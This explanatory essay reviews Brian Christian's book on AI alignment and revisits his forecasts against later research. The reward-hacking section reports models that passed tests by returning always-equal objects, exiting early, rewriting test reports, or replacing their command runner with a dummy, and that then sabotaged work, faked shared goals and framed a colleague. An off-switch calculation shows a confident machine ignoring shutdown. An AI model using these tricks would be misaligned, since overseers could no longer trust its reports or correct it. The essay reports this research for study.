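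In Christian's other example, which involves older children, an experimenter opens two latches on a transparent box to get some food, although the first latch visibly does nothing. Chimpanzees skip the useless latch, but three-year-olds copy both steps, even when they can say which one is silly, and five-year-olds do so even more. Christian says the children assume that someone who does something pointless on purpose must have a reason. If the experimenter has an obvious excuse for the extra step, such as an injury, the children leave it out. Their copying therefore involves guessing what the experimenter intends.

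A system that copied a person perfectly would also inherit that person's limits. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned from a database of human games which moves to consider. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and became the better player. It learned to predict the moves it would choose after a long search, which made its next search stronger.

### Inferring the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that observed behaviour seems intended to maximise. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then find a policy that earns that reward. Christian compares this to how toddlers of about 18 months will fetch a clothes peg for an adult straining to reach it.

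In an early experiment, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng applied the idea to a simple driving simulator. They assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features of the situation:

R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + …

One feature might record a collision and another the lane the car is in. The program looks for weights under which the human's driving scores better than its own, learns to drive well under those weights, and repeats this until its driving produces the same feature totals as the human's. It then earns as much reward as the human whatever the true weights are, because the reward is a weighted sum of those totals. Wiblin guessed that the method goes back and forth like this. Christian replied that it had two stages and was not really a cycle, but Wiblin's description fits Abbeel and Ng's algorithm better.

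A goal can be much simpler than the behaviour it produces. A driver wants to avoid hitting things, make progress and keep to the right except when passing. A system that copied the driver's actions would need examples of merging and overtaking in many different traffic situations, but the same few goals apply in all of them. A system that learns the goal can also do better than its teacher. Christian describes a model helicopter at Stanford that worked out which stunts a human pilot was attempting and then flew them better than the pilot could.

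The helicopter's pilot was trying to fly well and mostly succeeding. Inferring a goal is much harder when people act against their own wishes. Someone who drinks every evening may want to drink, or may want to stop but lack the self-control, and both explanations predict the same behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that this difficulty is general, since any behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it badly. Choosing the simplest combination does not solve the problem, because "this person wants exactly what they do" is about as simple as an explanation can be, and it treats every weakness as a preference. To rule it out, a designer has to add assumptions about how people go wrong, which cannot be inferred from the behaviour alone.

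Christian came to a similar worry through someone he knows who has an alcohol addiction. This person noticed that an app had learned to show them pictures of alcohol because their eyes lingered on such pictures. The same person might pour away every bottle in the house to avoid temptation. A program that gives more weight to the pouring than to the lingering relies on an assumption about which behaviour shows what the person wants. The book suggests letting people inspect the values a system has attributed to them and correct the mistakes. Their corrections give the system better evidence, provided its designers have set it to give more weight to what people say about themselves than to what they do.

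### Choosing between two clips

Both imitation and inverse reinforcement learning need someone who can at least attempt the task. In 2017, researchers including Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei tried to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Few people can demonstrate a backflip or describe one in terms of joints and forces, but most can recognise one. The robot began by wriggling at random. A person watched two short clips and picked the one that looked slightly more like a backflip. A second network, the reward model, learned from these choices to predict which movements the person would prefer. The robot practised to raise its predicted score, and the person then compared new clips. After about 900 choices, which took around an hour, the robot was doing backflips and landing them.

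The reward model gives each clip a score, R, and a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

The predicted probability that a person chooses the higher-scored option depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the gap is 1 and 88% when the gap is 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

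Wiblin called this work inverse reinforcement learning, while Christian said more carefully that it was "something like" it. Both methods learn a reward function, but inverse reinforcement learning uses what people do, while this work uses which of two results they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann's objection also applies to comparisons. The formula allows for random mistakes, which are more likely when two clips are almost equally good. But if people consistently prefer the worse clip because it looks better, the reward model learns their mistake as a preference.

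Christian was encouraged that the experiment worked at all, but he saw that it was far from addressing larger questions. For example, he imagined asking people to compare two front pages of the *New York Times* from 2030 and say which showed a happier world.

### From backflips to chatbots

Developers now use the same method to train chatbots. As Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, workers following a company's guidelines choose the better of two answers to a request, and a reward model learns from their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the chatbot on the workers' choices without a separate reward model.

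In 2021, Christian expected language models like GPT-3, which learned by filling in missing text, to reach the limits of that approach. People speak because they want something and have some idea of what the listener knows, and he saw no clear way to produce that kind of speech by fine-tuning a text predictor, which means training it further on a narrower task. He was right that developers would need more than text prediction. Li and colleagues list several methods that developers now apply afterwards, including reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. But these methods further train a text predictor, so his doubts about fine-tuning have held up less well. The methods' success also does not prove that prediction had reached its limits, since extra training may be a more efficient way to reach the same abilities.

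Christian later studied reward models at the University of Oxford. He and his colleagues took ten publicly available ones, with between 2 billion and 27 billion weights, and gave each one the question, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every possible reply of a single token, which is a word or fragment of a word that a language model handles as one unit. There were about 128,000 such replies for some models and 256,000 for others.

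One small model gave its highest score to "LOVE" and scored "wonder", "hope" and "bliss" nearly as high. It scored "Hitler", "murderers" and several slurs near the bottom, along with "blacks", which got almost the same score as "killers". Across the ten models, the researchers found that references to groups such as gay people, Black people and Jews scored systematically low. They suspect this is a side effect of training against harmful answers. If hateful answers often name these groups and workers reject those answers, a reward model could learn to give the names themselves low scores.

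The models' scores also differed, even between models the same developer had made for similar purposes, so the models are not interchangeable stand-ins for human preferences. They scored common words too highly and distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones. Rewording the question to be about something bad reversed this last pattern, much as framing changes people's answers.

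The study used one-word replies to an odd question, which differ greatly from the answers that reward models usually score. It also could not include the largest AI companies' reward models, because those companies had not released them. It still found a bias that an average accuracy score could hide, and its method does not require researchers to guess in advance which words to test.

### Machines that doubt their goals

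A reward model is still a fixed target for the system that trains on it. An ordinary reinforcement learner cannot represent the possibility that its reward function is wrong. If the designer tries to switch it off, that is just another obstacle to getting more reward. The last approach in the book is to leave the machine unsure of what people want.

Inverse reward design, from Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley, applies this to rewards that someone has written down. The machine uses the stated reward and the settings the designer had in mind to infer a range of goals that could have led the designer to write that reward. Suppose a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and the robot later comes to lava. A designer who hates lava and one who doesn't mind it could have written the same reward, because neither was thinking about lava. The robot therefore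 has reason to go around the lava or ask the designer about it. The method fails if the robot is wrong about which settings the designer considered, or mistakes the lava for an unusual kind of dirt.

Doubt can also give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it estimates that an action has a 70% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 30% chance of losing the owner 10. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, and the owner knows which case is true, the owner will allow the action only if it is good. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, so the machine does best by waiting and letting the owner decide whether to switch it off.

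But this reason shrinks as the machine learns. At 99.9% confidence, acting is worth 9.98 and waiting 9.99. If the owner also makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, waiting is worth only about 9.49, and the machine does better by ignoring the switch. In this example, it defers only while its confidence is below 95%, the rate at which the owner decides correctly. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference, in which a machine that has learned all it expects to learn from people has no further reason to obey them.

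A machine is sometimes right to override a person. Christian's example is a driver who has no hands on the wheel and, while reaching for a drink, knocks the button that turns off the autopilot. A car that kept steering would be doing what the driver wanted. But a machine with a wrong model of people can be just as confident as one with a correct model, and observing behaviour may never correct the error, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave. Christian was at first very excited by the idea of uncertain machines, but he came to see it as a tightrope, since a machine can fail by obeying too literally or by overruling people too readily. He thinks keeping the balance will take much better models of human irrationality than researchers have.

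Researchers have also tried to make machines cautious without relying on doubt, by penalising them for changing the world more than their task requires. It is hard to define which changes to penalise. In a joke that Christian repeats, a machine cures a patient's cancer and then kills the patient, so the outcome is the same as if it had done nothing. Alex Turner proposed picking a few goals at random and checking after each action whether the machine could still achieve them. In small simulated worlds, this was enough to stop it from doing things like breaking a vase. Christian found the results encouraging, but said it was "far from obvious" how to scale such work up to the real world.

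## How present failures connect to advanced AI, and how the book was received

Wiblin asked Christian whose views he felt closest to after about 100 interviews. Christian named Dario Amodei, who had recently left OpenAI and now runs the AI company Anthropic. When Christian began the book, he suspected that research on fairness and research on the long-term safety of AI were parts of one project. A parole score with six weights and a language model with 100 billion can both fail to do what people want. The people he spoke to were split about evenly on whether they agreed. Amodei told him early on that the problems were closely related even at a technical level. By 2021 Christian thought his own view had "aged well", since more people had adopted it than had abandoned it.

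### Concrete problems

In June 2016 Amodei and five colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which uses an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might knock over a vase to finish sooner, or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees it. It might need to judge its own work when people can check it only rarely. It might try something dangerous while learning, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Or it might carry habits that were safe in an office onto a factory floor, where they do harm.

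Christian admired the paper because it turned abstract worries into work that machine learning researchers could start at once. The factory example also overlaps with fairness, since a robot in an unfamiliar building and a face classifier trained on few darker-skinned women both have to handle cases that were rare in their training data. But Amodei and his colleagues discussed fairness only among related topics, outside their five problems, so they claimed a weaker connection between fairness and AI safety than Christian did.

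### The Uber crash

Christian's main example of the connection was an Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The car was driving itself when it hit her as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Christian told Wiblin that, as far as he understood, the car's training data contained no jaywalkers. If so, the car failed for the same reason as the program that labelled Black people as gorillas.

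Investigators from the NTSB, the US transport safety board, reconstructed what the software had made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane |
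| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore treated the woman as a new object each time and never detected that she was walking across the road. Christian described this fault correctly, but he was wrong that the label flickered between cyclist and pedestrian "tens of times per second". It changed several times in all, and the software never labelled her a pedestrian.

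His explanation also needs correcting. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system's design did not allow for jaywalking. The software assigned vehicles and bicycles the goal of following their lane, but it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that someone would cross there only if it classified them as a pedestrian for long enough to measure their movement. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its training for operators covered jaywalkers. The company knew that people crossed there, so the problem was more than a lack of training examples for the software. Too few pictures of people walking bicycles might explain why the software never recognised her as a pedestrian, but the investigators' account does not depend on that.

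Other decisions removed the last chances to stop. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for a second. Uber had added this delay to prevent violent stops after false alarms. After that, the software could brake hard only if this would avoid the collision completely. It would not, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. In a later reconstruction on a closed course, a standard car of the same model either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

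The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture, including its weak supervision of operators, as a contributing factor. Christian mentioned the distracted operator, the disabled brakes and Uber's decision to cut the crew from two people to one, none of which better training data would have fixed.

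The crash better fits another of Christian's worries, that models may become powerful enough to make the world match their simplifications. If a car's model leaves out jaywalking, the car may kill jaywalkers until people stop jaywalking, which would make the model accurate.

He also argued that the changing labels should have been a reason to slow down. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani found a way to measure this kind of uncertainty in a neural network. A program switches off a random part of the network, records its answer to a picture, and repeats this with other parts switched off. If the answers vary a lot, the network's answer is uncertain. The changing labels were already a sign of uncertainty in Uber's software, but it discarded an object's history whenever the label changed. After the crash, Uber made the software keep that history, along with other repairs. In Uber's simulation of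 the crash, the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

### Persuading by stories

Christian put fairness first in the book because readers already understand the harm when a program keeps someone in jail or misses a cancer. He could then move gradually to more capable systems and show how similar faults might get worse. He said on Wiblin and Harris's podcast that he preferred persuading readers "by osmosis", through a series of stories, to setting out a debate. He had little interest in interviewing people who thought advanced AI was a century away, and said that people who weren't worried wouldn't read the book anyway.

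This made the book readable, but it also left his central claim without a direct test. A reader who reads about biased hiring software in one chapter and a reward-hacking robot in a later one may feel that the two problems belong together without asking whether the same remedy would work for both.

### Whether cheating spreads

The thesis would be stronger if a small fault in today's training could lead to wider misbehaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found such an effect, now called emergent misalignment. They trained language models on insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice and asserted that humans should be enslaved.

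Those models had copied bad examples, but in November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. They used programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, with tests that a model could pass by a trick. Some models learned about the tricks from their instructions, and others from invented articles and papers added to their training data. Once the models were cheating regularly, the researchers gave them six tests of other misbehaviour. The models sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share their developers' goals.

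Anthropic also found three remedies: preventing the cheating, giving the models more varied safety training, and telling them during training that cheating was acceptable. The last works because a model that has permission to cheat does not learn to disobey by cheating.

Outsiders could not check the result directly because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four public models of 7 billion to 120 billion weights, and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. A model could cheat on their tasks by returning an object that compares as equal to any answer, ending the program with a success signal before the tests ran, or rewriting the test report to read "passed".

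When the instructions described the tricks but told the models not to use them, all four models learned to cheat in most versions of the training. The wider misbehaviour was uneven, averaging 4% to 6% across the six tests in the worst cases. Models that had learned the tricks from about 70,000 invented documents reached averages of 6% to 13%. The 13% average came from a small model that framed a colleague in 65% of trials on one test but misbehaved in no more than 5.5% on any other.

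The documents may have caused some of this. Two of the four models scored worse after reading them, before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models had not shown this drop. Yudelson and Ivanov therefore left the documents out in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (2026). They trained two public models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied programming tasks and let them find the tricks on their own. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. When it could not overwrite the tests, it replaced the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success.

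Both models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, but scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests, apart from one failure that Kimi had shown before training. The researchers then tried to provoke wider misbehaviour by telling the models that cheating was unsafe and unacceptable while still rewarding it. The models soon went back to cheating but otherwise behaved as before. Yet both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them on bad examples, as Betley had done.

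Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the documents teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait of a malicious character. Without the documents, a model may just learn useful tricks. This can't be the whole explanation, because Golechha and colleagues saw some misbehaviour in models given only instructions. The training may also have been too short, or too narrowly focused on software.

Two other studies fall between these results. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on examples of cheating at harmless tasks. The models found new ways to cheat, and some became more broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's researchers found no misalignment on their main measure in two models that had learned to hack rewards. But one sabotaged oversight more often, and the other showed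 more activity in an internal feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona.

Published work may also exaggerate the effect. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post wrote that several earlier attempts to produce it through reinforcement learning had failed and gone unpublished.

The evidence supports a conditional version of Christian's claim. Learning to cheat on a programming test can change how a model behaves elsewhere, but whether it does depends on the model and how it learned to cheat. The experiments don't test the other half of his thesis, because they start with reward hacking, not a biased parole score.

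### Conflicting aims

Christian's evidence that the two fields were converging was mostly about who was working together. He said technical safety researchers were writing more papers with fairness researchers and with technology companies. But people in the two fields can still disagree about whether to build general AI. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that the drive to build it grew out of ideologies with roots in eugenics, including effective altruism. They want developers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead. Someone who holds this view can agree with Amodei about unfamiliar data and still oppose building the general AI he is trying to make safe.

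Christian said that climate change and inequality were alignment problems. Societies chose targets such as quarterly profit or GDP per person, which track what people care about until someone optimizes them too far. He hoped that people might one day compare two imaginary societies, as they had compared clips of a robot attempting a backflip, and let a machine work out which policies would lead to the better one.

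Wiblin replied that people have long known that maximising profit harms the climate. The harm continues because some groups benefit and those who lose cannot coordinate or win the political fight. A better statement of the goal would not change that. Christian called this "totally fair" and agreed that advanced AI would also involve competing groups and races between developers.

The concession matters because most of the methods in the book assume one person with one set of wishes. Christian had planned a tenth chapter on what to do when people want different things, but the book was already about 18 months late. He mentioned the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The dispute over COMPAS is similar, since people disagree about which errors matter most, and in this respect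 the present and future problems do resemble each other.

### Three forecasts

Christian expected careless falsehood to cause trouble long before deliberate deception. A liar has to know what is true, guess what the listener believes and want them to believe something else, while a bullshitter just says whatever works. Christian's example was an OpenAI robot that was supposed to move an object to a particular point in space. It moved the object to a place that only looked right from the camera's angle, because nothing in its training had distinguished the two.

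Some recent behaviour is hard to place on either side of that line. When Golechha and colleagues added a common penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour, one model learned to cheat while its written reasoning misleadingly described an honest attempt. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised the trick and no longer needed to reason through it, which would make this closer to bullshit than to a lie.

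Researchers now test for deception anyway. One of Anthropic's six tests checked whether models pretend to share their developers' goals, and the models that had learned to cheat did pretend. Christian may have been right that other problems would come before deception, but he predicted "a long slog" before anyone needed to worry about it, and Anthropic published this result less than five years after the interview.

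Christian suggested some defences. An interrogator can ask a model a question, reset it to its earlier state, ask a different question, and check whether the answers contradict each other. The reset prevents the model from adjusting its second answer to fit the first. Researchers can also look inside a network to see what its parts represent, though Christian thought the tools for this were about five years behind the most capable models.

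His forecast about how advanced AI would arrive has held up better. Wiblin associated MIRI with the views that AI might improve very suddenly, that current methods cannot be made safe as systems become more powerful, and that superhuman AI would transform the world quickly. Christian shared none of these views. He expected a slow takeoff, in which AI gradually reaches and passes human ability through methods that would look familiar in 2021. He thought the likely route was to combine language models with systems like DeepMind's MuZero, which learns to predict the results of its moves in a game.

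Developers do still use familiar methods, training large networks to predict text and then improving them with reinforcement learning. That does not settle the dispute with MIRI, which was mainly about what happens once machines pass human ability. Progress can also be continuous and still too fast for safety work to keep up. Christian had told Wiblin that people seemed "up to the task" of aligning present-day systems. Anthropic's experiments give mixed evidence on that, since the cheating models sabotaged work but the researchers also found remedies. Christian still said he would rest easier if several hundred people were working on the futures MIRI feared, rather than the institute's 20 or 30 staff.

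The sceptics' view has held up worst. Christian recalled that in 2017 and 2018 they had pointed to sentences in which a machine could not tell what "it" referred to. Language models soon learned to do this, and he accused the sceptics of then changing their standard. Models that can find their way around a test harness far exceed that original standard. Christian added that if the sceptics were right, society would have wasted only a few tens of millions of dollars on insurance. Gebru and Torres would not accept that estimate, because they think the pursuit of general AI is itself harmful.

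When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, Christian expected a flood of misinformation. Two years later, he told Wiblin he was surprised that he had seen no evidence of widespread malicious use.

### Reviews and prizes

Critics liked the book. Ezra Klein, who interviewed Christian for the *New York Times* in 2021, called it the best book he had read on the main technical and moral questions about AI. The US National Academies gave it a science communication award in 2022, and in 2024 the *New York Times* put it first in a list of the five best books on AI. Christian said computer scientists were among its keenest readers, although they already knew much of the story.

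Several reviewers who worried about catastrophic risks changed their minds about the book as they read it. They had reason to distrust it at first because it begins with biased software. One had expected vague arguments and searched for mistakes, but found that Christian dealt with each apparent omission a few pages later. The book won this reviewer over because most of its ideas had passed practical tests. Because it relies on recent research, however, it might be obsolete within a decade or two.

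Another reviewer valued the history of ideas most, but noticed that Christian does not always connect his examples to the problems that safety researchers discuss. The creatures that starved among the trees, for instance, show how a system can acquire goals that differ from the objective of the process that shaped it, but a reader new to the field could miss the connection.

A third reviewer found it hard to tell how serious a threat Christian thinks AI is, which is a natural result of persuading by stories. This reviewer also disputed his proposal that people should be able to inspect and correct an app's model of what they want, arguing that Facebook's model of a user may be too complicated for the user to understand, so such a rule could force the company to use a cruder one. The reviewer doubted that the rule would help the person with an alcohol addiction much, and thought a rule aimed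 at that problem would work better.

Readers also argued about the gorilla labels. One reviewer wrote that the good solution was to add more Black people to the training data. A commenter replied that the program also mistook white people for dogs and seals, but that only the gorilla label repeated an old racist slur, a difference the program could not have learned from photographs alone.
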